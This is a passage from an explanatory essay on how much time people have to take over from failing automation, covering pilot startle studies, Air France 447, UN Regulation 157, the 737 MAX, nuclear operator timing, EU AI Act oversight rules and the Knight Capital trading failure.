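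Use of the breathing technique also declined quickly, from about two-thirds of pilots to half within the session. At the end of the training, 64% of all the pilots said they would use it in future, but this was a poor guide to what they did under pressure. Two months later, 18 pilots answered a follow-up questionnaire. Half of them had experienced a real startle or surprise since the training, and only one of those had used the technique to control their emotions. Seven respondents had used it in other circumstances and found it calming.

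Another airline taught pilots a simpler method, which was to turn their head slowly from the side window, across the instruments, to their colleague. Landman found that very few pilots used it in the simulator scenario that followed, and that pilots had a low opinion of it. She suspected that the airline had not explained it enough or given pilots enough practice.

*The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots* (Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues, 2020) gives clearer evidence of what a pause does, because it included a control group. Twelve airline pilots learned a routine called COOL, and twelve others practised the same flights without it. The letters stand for calm down (breathe and relax), observe (call out the basic instrument readings), outline (say what the problem might be) and lead (make a plan and carry it out). Each pilot then flew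 alone through four emergencies: flaps that extended on one side only, cargo that slid towards the tail, a false stall alarm and an airspeed display that gradually went wrong.

| What the experimenters scored | Average share of criteria met with COOL | Average share met without it |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate control of the aircraft | 55% | 78% |
| Diagnosis of the problem | 50% | 50% |
| Later decisions | 60% | 34% |

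The differences in immediate control and in later decisions were both statistically significant. The routine made pilots plan better and fly worse at first.

The cargo scenario shows how the delay can arise. The shifting load pitched the nose up violently, and pilots had to push it down at once. Ten of the 12 pilots with COOL let the nose rise above 20 degrees, and only four of those ten brought it back below 20 within 10 seconds of the shift. Without COOL, eight pilots exceeded 20 degrees and six of them recovered within 10 seconds. Sound recordings survived for eight of the ten COOL pilots who exceeded 20 degrees, and five of these eight started reading out their instruments before bringing the nose down. One took a deep breath, then reported a nose angle above 30 degrees, the bank angle and a stall warning before trying to recover. The experimenters had told all the pilots that flying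 the aircraft came first, and all had agreed.

The premature start doesn't explain everything. When the flaps extended unevenly, all 12 pilots without COOL kept the bank angle under 40 degrees, while four of the 12 with COOL did not. Recordings survived for two of those four, and neither pilot had begun reading out instruments. They may have been thinking about the routine, or the difference may be chance.

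COOL was meant to help pilots reframe, but there is no sign that it did. In each scenario, the two groups made the same number of correct diagnoses, and nobody in either group worked out that the cargo had moved. The routine did not make pilots calmer either. Those using it reported somewhat more anxiety and mental effort, though neither difference was statistically significant.

The benefit probably came from caution. The experimenters gave credit for decisions that a pilot can make without knowing the cause of the problem, such as leaving the flaps alone, flying higher than instructed and lining up with the runway from further out. These decisions still matter. After the cargo shifted, one pilot in the control group extended the flaps fully and lost control, and the experimenters had to stop the flight before it crashed.

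The pilots took the test straight after the training, when the routine was fresh in their minds. That may have exaggerated the harm as well as the benefit, because some were perhaps too keen to try the routine. Landman and colleagues suggest shortening it, practising when to start it and adding "fly" as an explicit first step. Some pilots proposed that in a crew of two, only the pilot who isn't flying should read out the instruments, so that the other can keep control of the aircraft.

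## Air France 447: four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The autopilot had disconnected four minutes and 23 seconds earlier, after the plane's speed sensors iced up. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the BEA, France's air accident investigation authority, reconstructs the takeover almost second by second from recorders that had spent 23 months on the seabed. The engines worked normally until the crash. The speed displays recovered from the icing within about a minute, but by then the crew's actions had created a worse problem.

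The flight carried three pilots so they could take turns resting. The captain left the cockpit at about 2:02 UTC. The copilot in the right-hand seat was flying, and the copilot in the left-hand seat, who had more than five times as many hours on this type of aircraft, was monitoring. The flying pilot had been uneasy about the stormy region ahead and had several times raised the idea of climbing above the cloud.

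### The first minute

Aircraft measure their airspeed with pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. The faster the aircraft flies, the more this pressure exceeds that of the surrounding air. Heaters normally keep the probes clear, but at high altitude ice crystals can collect inside faster than the heaters melt them. When crystals blocked the A330's three probes, the measured pressure dropped. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60, although the aircraft had barely slowed.

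Once the three speeds disagreed too much, the autopilot disconnected, and then so did the automatic control of engine power. The flight controls also switched from normal law to alternate law. A control law is the set of rules computers use to turn the pilot's stick movements into movements of the aircraft. Under normal law, the aircraft can't stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. The version of alternate law on this flight removed that protection and left only a stall warning.

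| Time (UTC) | Seconds since disconnection | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | 0 | The autopilot disconnects and the flying pilot says "I have the controls" |
| 2:10:10 | 5 | The stall warning sounds for about a second, then again briefly |
| 2:10:16 | 11 | The monitoring pilot says "we've lost the speeds"; the flying pilot raises the nose to 11 degrees in ten seconds |
| 2:10:36 | 31 | The left-hand display is correct again and shows 223 knots |
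| 2:10:51 | 46 | A continuous stall warning begins at about 37,500 feet |
| About 2:11:06 | 61 | All three speed displays agree, at 185 knots |
| 2:11:42 | 97 | The captain returns as the aircraft falls through about 35,000 feet |
| 2:14:28 | 263 | The aircraft hits the sea |

The flying pilot took over quickly, between about two and five seconds after the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft rolled to the right for about two seconds before anyone moved a stick, and by the fifth second he had raised the nose enough to set off the stall warning. Surprised pilots in the stall experiment by Landman and colleagues took a similar time, averaging 4.1 seconds.

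The pilot had to correct the roll because the aircraft no longer did so itself. He overcorrected, moving the stick almost fully from side to side. He also pulled it back, which the situation did not require. The BEA found in a simulation that without his inputs the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left, but its nose angle and height would have changed little.

The aircraft was soon climbing at up to 7,000 feet a minute. At that altitude, an airliner can climb so fast only by trading speed for height. A display reading of about 275 knots corresponds to roughly 460 knots, or 237 metres a second, through the thin air. If we ignore drag and engine power, the speed left after climbing 3,000 feet (914 metres) is

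√(237² − 2 × 9.8 × 914) ≈ 196 metres a second, or about 380 knots

So the climb alone would cost about 80 knots of true speed, and drag made the loss greater.

This loss of speed brought the aircraft close to a stall. To stay level, a slower aircraft needs a larger angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air. In cruise, the A330's normal angle of attack is only about 1.5 degrees below the one that sets off the stall warning. Slowing by about 40 knots in level flight uses up that margin, and the displayed speed eventually fell by 90 knots.

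The monitoring pilot noticed the climb and told his colleague several times to go down. The flying pilot lowered the nose to about 6 degrees, which was not enough to stop the climb. The monitoring pilot went back to working on the failure and began calling the captain. He also switched the right-hand display to another source of speed data, probably to help his colleague. The new source was still wrong, while the old one was about to recover, so the flying pilot saw a false speed for longer.

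When the continuous stall warning began, the pilot at the controls applied full power and pulled the nose up again. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then began to fall.

The pilots knew at once that the autopilot had disconnected, and about 11 seconds later both said that something was wrong with the speed readings. This is level 1 of situation awareness, and they never showed that they got much further. The left-hand speed was wrong for only 29 seconds, but by the time all three displays agreed, the crew also had a stall to understand and good reason to distrust the instruments that could have revealed it.

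They also had much less than 263 seconds to prevent the crash. The BEA thought it was doubtless too late by the time the captain returned, but said a very determined crew who understood the stall might perhaps have recovered at about 2:12. Experts cited in the Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026), a French appeal court's summary of the faults it found, considered the aircraft still recoverable at 35,000 feet, about its height when the captain returned. The crew therefore probably had between one and a half and two minutes.

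### Why the cues misled the pilots

Air France's procedure for unreliable airspeed was to switch off the automatic systems, set a nose angle and engine power known to be safe, and then look up more exact values. Neither copilot called for it. Both had practised it in a simulator within the previous six months, but in that exercise the speeds disagreed and no failure messages appeared. On the real flight, a series of messages appeared, but none showed that the airspeed was the cause, even though the computers had detected the mismatch.

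The stall warning depended on the faulty speed data, because the angle of attack that triggers it is higher at low speeds. During the first brief warnings, the blocked probes made the measured speed so low that this threshold jumped to about 10 degrees, and the warning stopped when it should have continued. It probably seemed like a false alarm to the pilots.

The computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings whenever all three measured speeds were below 60 knots, because the sensors need enough airflow to work. Deep in the stall, the measured speeds fell below that limit and the stall warning stopped. When the flying pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speeds became valid and the warning returned. At least twice, he then raised the nose and the warning stopped again. A pilot relying on the warning would have concluded that lowering the nose caused the stall and raising it ended it.

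This reversal began only after about 2:11:45, so it can't explain why the crew did not respond to the earlier warning, which had sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Neither copilot mentioned that warning or the accompanying shaking. They may not have registered the warning. The BEA cites experiments in which people absorbed in a visual task missed sounds, and another alert had already been sounding for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous warning began. Alternatively, the copilots may have heard the warning but not believed it.

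The flight director gave the flying pilot a reason not to believe the stall warning. The flight director is a pair of bars on the main display that show how to move the controls to follow a chosen flight path. The bars disappeared when the airspeed readings differed and came back when two of the readings matched. Before the failure, the bars had shown how to hold 35,000 feet. For most of the continuous stall warning, they showed how to climb at 1,400 feet a minute. The pilot could have noticed the change only by reading the mode labels on his display.

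Following the bars could have led him to a nose angle of about 12.5 degrees. The stall-warning procedure for take-off uses the same figure, so he may have thought the bars agreed with his training. This explanation is plausible, but he never said he was following the bars, and the investigators had to recalculate their position because the recorder did not store it.

He may also have feared that the aircraft was flying too fast. One failure message gave a maximum speed but no minimum. At about the time the continuous warning began, the speed reading jumped as the probe cleared, and an arrow on his display indicated that the aircraft was accelerating. He had been trained to associate shaking with excessive speed as well as with stalls, although on the A330 it occurs only near a stall. Fifty-one seconds after the warning began, he said "I have the impression we have speed", then cut the power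 to idle and tried to extend the speed brakes.

These actions are good evidence that he feared overspeed at that point, but weaker evidence of what he believed when he first pulled back on the stick. The false speed readings had been far too low, so a pilot who trusted them would have suspected a stall. Applying full power also fits a stall better than an overspeed. He was probably switching between the two explanations, and his responses to one worked against his responses to the other.

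### Why the captain could not diagnose the stall

The captain had probably heard the stall warning and felt the shaking as he approached the cockpit. Within seconds of his arrival, the warning stopped and the recorded speeds became invalid. The aircraft was near the altitude it had been at when he left the cockpit, with its nose raised and its engines near full power, but it was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute.

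The angle of attack, the angle at which air meets the wings, would have resolved this contradiction, but the cockpit did not display it. When the last values were recorded, the nose was 16 degrees above the horizon, which by itself suggested a climb. But the aircraft was falling at 108 knots while moving over the ground at 107, so the air was hitting the wings from far below.

To make sense of what he saw, the captain needed to know that the speed readings had failed, that the aircraft had climbed 3,000 feet, and that the stall warning had sounded for almost a minute. The copilots told him that they had lost control and had "tried everything", but they could not clearly explain what had happened because they had not understood it themselves. According to the BEA, he would have had to question them about the sequence of events, but the urgency of the situation and the stress in the monitoring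 pilot's voice made that difficult.

Unlike the supervisor who found the cause at Three Mile Island, the captain had only 166 seconds before impact, and the most important warning kept stopping and starting.

### How other crews fared

To help judge whether another crew would have reacted in the same way, the investigators studied 13 other flights on which A330s or A340s had lost reliable airspeed in cruise.

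| | The 13 other flights | Air France 447 |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot disconnected by itself | All 13 | Yes |
| Crew applied the unreliable-airspeed procedure | None | No |
| Stall warning sounded | 9 | Yes |
| Longest continuous loss of valid speed | 3 minutes 20 seconds | About 1 minute from the initial icing |
| Change in height | About 1,000 feet, apart from deliberate descents | Unplanned climb of 3,000 feet, then a fall to the sea |

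Most of these crews concentrated on the flight path. They held a normal nose angle, or descended to gain a larger safety margin. Four did not recognise that the airspeed was unreliable, but their aircraft still stayed within safe limits. Keeping the nose at the same angle required much less understanding than finding the fault. At least one of these flights had false airspeed readings for much longer than Air France 447 did, so a long loss of reliable readings does not by itself lead to a crash.

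The BEA also compared reports and statements from crews in 17 similar events, two of which were among the 13. These crews found the situation hard to analyse and rarely used the procedure. They noticed the stall warning, but many thought it was inconsistent with what the aircraft was doing. On their flights the warning usually came from brief turbulence, and holding the aircraft steady was enough. Such experience could teach pilots to ignore the stall warning, which was real on Air France 447.

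The closest parallel to the Air France 447 crew's excessive first input came on a Brazilian TAM flight in 2003, whose crew recovered. When the autopilot disconnected, both pilots pulled back, one of them as far as the stick would go, and the nose rose by 8 degrees. Their inputs set off the stall warning several times, but each time they pushed the nose down hard. Passengers briefly experienced negative g, but the aircraft's altitude varied by less than 600 feet.

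Other pilots had mistaken a stall for excessive speed. In 1974, the crew of a Northwest Airlines Boeing 727 took off with the pitot heating switched off. Ice blocked the probes during the climb, and the displayed speed rose to more than 400 knots. When the stall warning shook the control column, the crew took it for the shaking from flying too fast and tried to slow down. The aircraft stalled and crashed. Their displayed speed was falsely high, which makes their mistake easier to understand than a fear of overspeed on Air France 447 would be.

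These comparisons can't show how often an airspeed failure leads to a crash. The BEA left out several known events for lack of information, and excluded the TAM flight from its 13 cases because it had no crew report. Crews who died could not have given reports, so the study was bound to consist mostly or entirely of flights that ended safely. It is better evidence of which reactions were common, and these included failing to use the procedure and doubting the stall warning. None of the crews in the 13 cases kept raising the nose for as long as the flying pilot did on Air France 447.

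### Weighing the causes

The BEA attributes the excessive force of the first inputs to startle and emotional shock, made worse by a lack of practice in handling the aircraft at high altitude. It uses "startle effect" loosely, to include surprise and stress. The recorders did not directly measure any of these, so this explanation is an inference from what the pilot did and said, and from his earlier worries about the weather.

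*Startle Effect* (Jackman, 2012) describes a later incident that supports this. In 2011, a gust set off the overspeed warning on an A340 flying from Caracas to Paris. The monitoring pilot disconnected the autopilot and held the stick up to three-quarters of the way back for six seconds. He later had no memory of doing so. The BEA thought he had probably acted by reflex because he was startled.

But a reflex lasting six seconds doesn't explain more than a minute of mostly nose-up inputs. The BEA says this persistence is harder to understand than the first pull. It suggests that the pilot may have been absorbed in correcting the roll or reading messages, or may have been carrying out his earlier plan to climb without fully meaning to. Even the first pull may have been an attempt to correct an apparent loss of altitude, since the blocked probes also made the displayed altitude drop by about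 300 feet. Startle is a reasonable explanation for the first few seconds, but surprise and the misleading cues probably mattered more after that.

Training and cockpit design made the mistakes more likely. The copilots had never trained in flying by hand at high altitude, where the autopilot normally flew the aircraft. Bainbridge had warned about this loss of practice. They had practised approaching a stall only at much lower altitudes, in exercises where they expected the warning. But other crews with the same displays and similar training kept their aircraft under control. These weaknesses help explain why the crew did not recognise the stall, but not why this aircraft climbed into one when others didn't.

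The pilots coordinated poorly and lost a chance to correct the mistake. The flying pilot never said what he was trying to do. The A330's two control sticks are at the outer sides of the cockpit, where one pilot can't easily see the other's inputs. The monitoring pilot asked for a descent but did not give a nose angle to aim for, and he did not watch long enough to confirm that the climb had stopped. At 2:11:37 he took the controls, but the flying pilot took them back almost at once without saying so.

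French courts have disagreed about how much the companies' failings contributed to the crash. In 2023 a court acquitted Airbus and Air France because it found errors but no indisputable causal link with the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). On 21 May 2026, the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026) convicted both of involuntary manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum. It rejected the argument that only the pilots' faults had caused the crash. It blamed Airbus for, among other things, the lack of a clear failure message and underrating the danger of the fault, and Air France for inadequate training and not acting enough on earlier incidents. Both companies said they would appeal. Airbus' *AF447 Flight* (2026) points out that the ruling contradicts the acquittal and the prosecutors' own earlier submissions.

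The appeal court held that a message naming the cause of the failure would have enabled the crew to react properly. Such a message might well have stopped the monitoring pilot from searching through other faults while the aircraft climbed. But on nine of the 13 other flights, the crew apparently recognised that the airspeed was unreliable and still did not apply the procedure, which gives some reason to doubt the court's conclusion. The accident recordings can show what the pilots did and what their displays probably showed, but not what the pilots would have done with a better message. To test that, researchers would have to surprise many crews with the failure in a simulator and show the message to only some of them.

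## How much time rules and designers allow

On Air France 447, the time available depended on how fast the aircraft was losing speed and height. In other cases, rules or designers set in advance how long a person will have. Before a car, an airliner or a reactor goes into service, its designers have to show what happens when something fails, and sometimes a safe outcome depends on a person doing the right thing in time.

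### Ten seconds in a car

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that keep their lane and control their speed without the driver's help. The first version limited them to 60 km/h. The current series of amendments allows up to 130 km/h on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand". It requires the following sequence:

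- The request starts with a visual signal plus a sound, a vibration or both. If the driver is using the car's own screen for something else, such as a film, that activity stops.
- Within 4 seconds, the car has to step up the warning and add a signal the driver can feel, unless it is standing still.
- If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car has to start a minimum-risk manoeuvre, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the request began.

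The car keeps driving itself until the driver takes over or the manoeuvre starts. In the manoeuvre, it turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared. It should stop wherever the risk is lowest, such as on the hard shoulder, if it can change lanes safely to get there. Otherwise it stops in its own lane. The driver can take over at any point during the manoeuvre. Once the car has stopped, it can't move off again without manual input.

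The regulation requires the car to ask the driver to take over early enough that it can still stop before a planned event, such as its motorway exit. At 130 km/h, the car covers 361 metres in 10 seconds and another 163 metres while braking to a stop at 4 m/s², so it has to ask at least 524 metres before the exit, assuming it doesn't slow down earlier.

If the sensors detect an unexpected obstacle less than 10 seconds away, the car can't wait for the driver to take over. The regulation requires it to be able to stop for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane from any speed at which it operates, and to brake as hard as necessary if a collision is imminent. In most of the takeover experiments, by contrast, drivers had to avoid the obstacle themselves. The regulation doesn't make the driver the main defence against a collision, even though the car may not be able to prevent every one.

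Ten seconds is enough for most drivers to make a first input, although the slowest may need nearly all of it. It may not be enough to understand the traffic, since viewers of motorway clips needed about 7 to 12 seconds just to count and place the cars.

The 10 seconds are the minimum wait for a driver who doesn't respond, and a driver who does respond may get less. The car can hand over as soon as the driver holds the wheel and appears attentive, and looking mainly at the road ahead can be enough to count as attentive. Someone who does both after 3 seconds may be in control before noticing a van alongside.

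The car must also check in advance that the driver is available to take over. It must have detected at least two signs of this, such as blinking or head movements, within the last 30 seconds. If it hasn't, it warns the driver for up to 15 seconds and then issues a takeover request. So if a driver fell asleep just after passing the check, 55 seconds could pass before the car began to stop. This delay matters little while the automation is working. If a severe failure occurs during it, the car may start the stopping manoeuvre at once, but it may no longer be able to do everything the regulation normally requires.

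Stopping is also risky, because a car standing in a motorway lane is a hazard to traffic behind it. This is probably why the regulation allows speeds above 60 km/h only for cars that can change lanes during the manoeuvre.

### From a fixed number to a safety case

Later amendments seem to have left the 10-second rule unchanged. *UN R157* (2022), a page on the vehicle-rule tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, lists four supplements up to June 2025, on matters such as lane changes and electromagnetic interference. Their summaries include no change to the 10 seconds. GlobalAutoRegs also lists further supplements due for a vote in March 2027.

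In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One part of the rules, draft Regulation 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of it on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) describes a proposal under which Regulation 157 would no longer apply to lane-keeping systems approved under the new rules.

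The new rules still cover cars that need a person to take over. These cars must check that the person is ready before handing over control, and must bring themselves to a safe state if the person doesn't respond, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the car-security company AUTOCRYPT. But regulators heard at a March 2026 meeting, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), that the drafts rely less on fixed pass-or-fail tests and more on monitoring cars in use and on a safety case, the manufacturer's documented argument that its system is safe.

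One advantage of this approach is that a safety case could justify the kind of adaptive time budget that Liang and colleagues proposed. However, it makes the result depend more on what the manufacturer assumes about people. Aviation has relied on such assumptions for decades, and on the Boeing 737 MAX they proved wrong in two crashes within five months.

### A few seconds in an aircraft

Under long-standing US guidance on testing autopilots, test pilots wait before correcting a simulated failure, typically three seconds in cruise and one second on approach, when a crew should be paying closer attention. The wait starts when a pilot would recognise the failure, so it covers only the reaction. Recognition takes additional time, which depends on how obvious the failure is.

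The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack was already high. Boeing added a program called MCAS to counteract this. It moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. As delivered, MCAS could act on a reading from one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, so one faulty sensor could set it off.

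Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated when it shouldn't. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognise the unwanted movement, counter it with the normal controls, and act immediately to relieve the force on the control column. If the movement continued, they would follow a memorised procedure and switch off the electric motor that moved the stabiliser. These assumptions were consistent with guidance from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Based on these assumptions, Boeing classified the hazard as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", and the classification determined how strict the safety requirements would be.

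The NTSB gives no figure for "immediately". A 2020 report by the US House transportation committee says Boeing assumed pilots would respond in four seconds. It also says one of Boeing's test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator session and judged the outcome catastrophic.

Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but it simulated only the stabiliser movement and not the other effects of a faulty sensor. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column get heavier and watched the nose drop. On both accident flights, the captain's control column began shaking around take-off to warn of a stall, and the crews received alerts that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews already had several possible problems to work on before MCAS first moved the stabiliser.

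Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The crew countered the first nose-down movement with the trim switches on the control wheel, but MCAS was designed to start again 5 seconds after they released the switches if the measured angle of attack was still too high. The crew then extended the flaps, which kept MCAS from acting for almost 2 minutes, until they retracted them. They probably didn't know that the flaps had stopped it. Over the next 6 minutes, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, or about once every 18 seconds. The crew countered each movement until the last few, which they only partly reversed.

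These pilots repeatedly responded promptly by the usual measure, but they never identified the movement as one they could switch off. A different crew had worked this out on the aircraft's previous flight, after several nose-down movements, and had landed safely. That flight shows that pilots could solve the problem, but not that designers could count on them to do so at once.

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA added details of the warning signs to the flight manual and told pilots to leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight. Four months later, MCAS activated on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The captain began using the trim switches about 12 seconds after the stabiliser started to move, though he may well have been pulling on the column before then. After a second activation, the crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them. But the aircraft was still trimmed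 nose-down, so they had to keep pulling hard to fly level. About 32 seconds before impact, the electric trim worked again, which suggests someone had switched it back on. MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

In the timing test, this crew detected the problem and completed much of the diagnosis, but had trouble with the action. The procedure stopped the stabiliser from moving further but did not undo the movement that had already happened. A designer who counts only the seconds until the pilot picks the right procedure will miss this problem.

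The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said there was a gap between the assumptions used to certify the 737 MAX and what the crews experienced. The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It said Boeing should reassess the aircraft taking account of every alert that could accompany a failure, other manufacturers should do the same for their airliners, and the FAA should pass the advice on to foreign regulators. It also said the FAA should develop proper methods for testing assumptions about pilots and write them into its rules. The last two recommendations were that the FAA set design standards for systems that show crews which action matters most, and then require such systems.

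The weakness was known before 2019. A joint study by the FAA and the industry found in 2002 that existing methods of assessing human error were not very satisfactory. The NTSB also compared the two crews' problems with the confusing failure messages on Air France 447.

The FAA let the 737 MAX fly again in November 2020 with redesigned software. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and doesn't act if they disagree too much. It activates only once each time the angle gets too high, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the column. Pilots also have to train for it in a simulator. A US law passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to consider realistic pilot response times in their safety assessments when they make significant changes to an existing airliner.

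The software changes probably matter most, because they make a fast diagnosis much less important. The law is harder to judge, because "realistic" improves on "immediate" but doesn't specify which pilots to test, with how many alarms, or how many must succeed.

### Minutes in a nuclear plant

Nuclear designers are generally more pessimistic about operators. Automatic systems handle the first part of an emergency, and the safety analysis counts on people only later. In the United States, the American Nuclear Society's standard ANSI/ANS 58.8, first published in 1984 and revised in 1994 and 2019, gives criteria for how much time must pass before the analysis can count on operators to act.

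The standard separates the time operators need to recognise and diagnose an event from the time they need to carry out the response. The early editions set minimum delays before a designer could count on operators' first action. These delays lasted minutes, with more time added for rarer accidents and for each additional control operators had to move. If the plant would be damaged before that time had passed, the designer had to automate the action or change the plant.

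The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) doesn't accept a standard delay as sufficient proof that operators can act in time. In a 1997 notice about replacing automatic actions with manual ones, it asked plants to consider what information would show operators that they needed to act, whether they had procedures and training for it, what conditions they would work in, and whether they could recover from a plausible mistake in time. For manual backups to digital protection systems, NRC reviewers compare the time available with the time required, and look more closely when the margin is under 30 minutes. The UK regulator expects automatic protection against any fault that develops faster than about 30 minutes.

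Allowing minutes makes sense here because operators often can't see the cause, and because crews work through written procedures and check each other's actions. In the early 1980s, researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory timed operators in control-room simulators to help set criteria of this kind. Those measurements are a better basis than a test pilot's deliberate three-second wait, although crews in a training simulator expect something to go wrong.

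The operators at Three Mile Island would have needed more than 30 minutes to diagnose the accident. They also cut back emergency pumps that were working as designed. A rule that nobody needs to act for 30 minutes doesn't prevent someone from making that kind of mistake after five minutes.

### No stated time for AI

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes many used in hiring, credit, policing and critical infrastructure. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on automated output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that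 brings it to a safe state.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't set a response time. One number could hardly suit both a program that ranks job applications over a week and one that helps control a power grid. The article also doesn't spell out a general equivalent of the minimum-risk manoeuvre, so a system can have a stop button without a rule for what happens if nobody presses it. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. In most cases, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, so the process waits however long they take.

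The Act requires oversight to be "effective", and a stop button that nobody can reach in time arguably doesn't meet that requirement. A provider could show that its overseers can act in time by using the nuclear method of comparing how long they need with how long they have. Article 14 doesn't expressly require this comparison.

As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to most high-risk uses and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for the second.

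### The figures side by side

| | Time allowed | What the person must do in it | Evidence behind it | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car under UN Regulation 157 | At least 10 s after the request, except in a severe failure | Take the wheel and look at the road | Takeover experiments support it for a first input, less so for understanding | The car brakes to a stop |
| Airliner, autopilot failure in cruise | About 3 s after recognition | Start correcting the flight path | A convention for test flights | The aircraft may move further from its intended path |
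| 737 MAX as first certified | About 4 s, according to the House committee | Recognise the unwanted trim and counter it | Simulator tests without the accompanying alarms | The aircraft stays trimmed nose-down and can dive |
| Nuclear plant | Minutes, and about 30 in the UK | Diagnose the event and carry out a procedure | Simulator timings and reviews of each plant | Automatic protection covers the early phase only |
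| High-risk AI under Article 14 | None stated | Understand the system, and override or stop it if necessary | No figure to support | No general rule |

The designs that allow people the least time also have some of the weakest fallbacks. If a driver doesn't take over in time, the car will usually stop, but the MAX crews had no fallback. This is partly because an airliner can't pull over, but Boeing could have designed MCAS to compare two sensors from the start, as it later did. When a design gives people only a few seconds to respond, its designers have reason to ask whether a person needs to do the task.

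### Who gets the blame

In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that people in these positions can become a "moral crumple zone" after an accident. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, they absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

She argues that control of an automated system is spread over many people, including designers, managers and the staff who write procedures, but people still hold whoever was at the controls mainly responsible. That person is easy to identify and was the last person who could have acted. So after an accident, people tend to ask why the operator didn't step in, and pay less attention to whether the operator had a realistic chance to do so. Her main examples are Three Mile Island and Air France 447, where early accounts stressed human error even though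 the displays had misled the crews.

Such cases can be hard to judge. In 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road, and she became the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but it didn't sound an alert until 0.2 seconds before, too late for anyone to react. Prosecutors charged the safety driver and not the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. That looks like a moral crumple zone, but the driver's job was to watch the road, and federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. An attentive driver might well have seen Herzberg in time.

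Elish's examples show that people who had little control can be blamed, but not how often this happens, because she chose cases that illustrate the pattern. Some later cases don't fit it. The French appeal court convicted Airbus and Air France over flight 447, though this took 17 years. After the MAX crashes, the NTSB aimed its recommendations at the certification process rather than the crews.

There is also a reasonable case for keeping people responsible. An operator who must answer for the outcome has a reason to stay awake, practise and refuse to use a system that seems unsafe. If operators could always blame the machine, and manufacturers its unpredictability, there might be nobody for victims to hold responsible, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. Even when operators can't control how fast they understand a situation in the final seconds, they often control earlier decisions,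 such as whether to drive drunk.

These arguments support holding people responsible for how they prepare and whether they pay attention when it is their job to, but not blaming them for failing to do in four seconds what most trained people can't do in ten. The threat of punishment can make people more careful beforehand, but it does little to help them diagnose a failure faster. A fair test would be whether a competent, prepared person with the same displays would usually have succeeded in the time available.

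Drivers of automated cars will increasingly face this question. The FIA, the international motoring federation, argues in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that responsibility should not pass to the user while the automated system is driving. That principle is less clear in the seconds around a takeover than during the rest of the drive. Regulation 157 requires cars to carry a recorder that stores interactions between the system and the driver. The record could clear a driver whose car never issued a takeover request. It could also show that a driver took the wheel two seconds before a crash and was formally in control, but not whether they understood what was about to happen.

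## When a process moves faster than people can follow

The rules for cars, aircraft and power stations mostly assume that a person who gets enough warning can take over. Some processes are too fast for any realistic warning to be enough. They can cause harm before anyone responds, change faster than anyone can learn the new situation, or generate requests for help faster than staff can answer them. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with the others. For example, hiring more staff shortens a queue of requests but doesn't help with a price crash that lasts 25 milliseconds.

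### Losing $170,000 a second

Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, used an automated router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the exchanges. New software for the router went live on 1 August 2012. The SEC, the US markets regulator, found in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) that a technician had missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the new code, and that nobody had checked.

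All the servers still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused the flag that once switched this function on, which was a yes-or-no setting on each order. The function originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of the program and didn't retest the function. So when flagged orders reached the eighth server, it kept sending new orders to the market, however many shares Knight had already traded.

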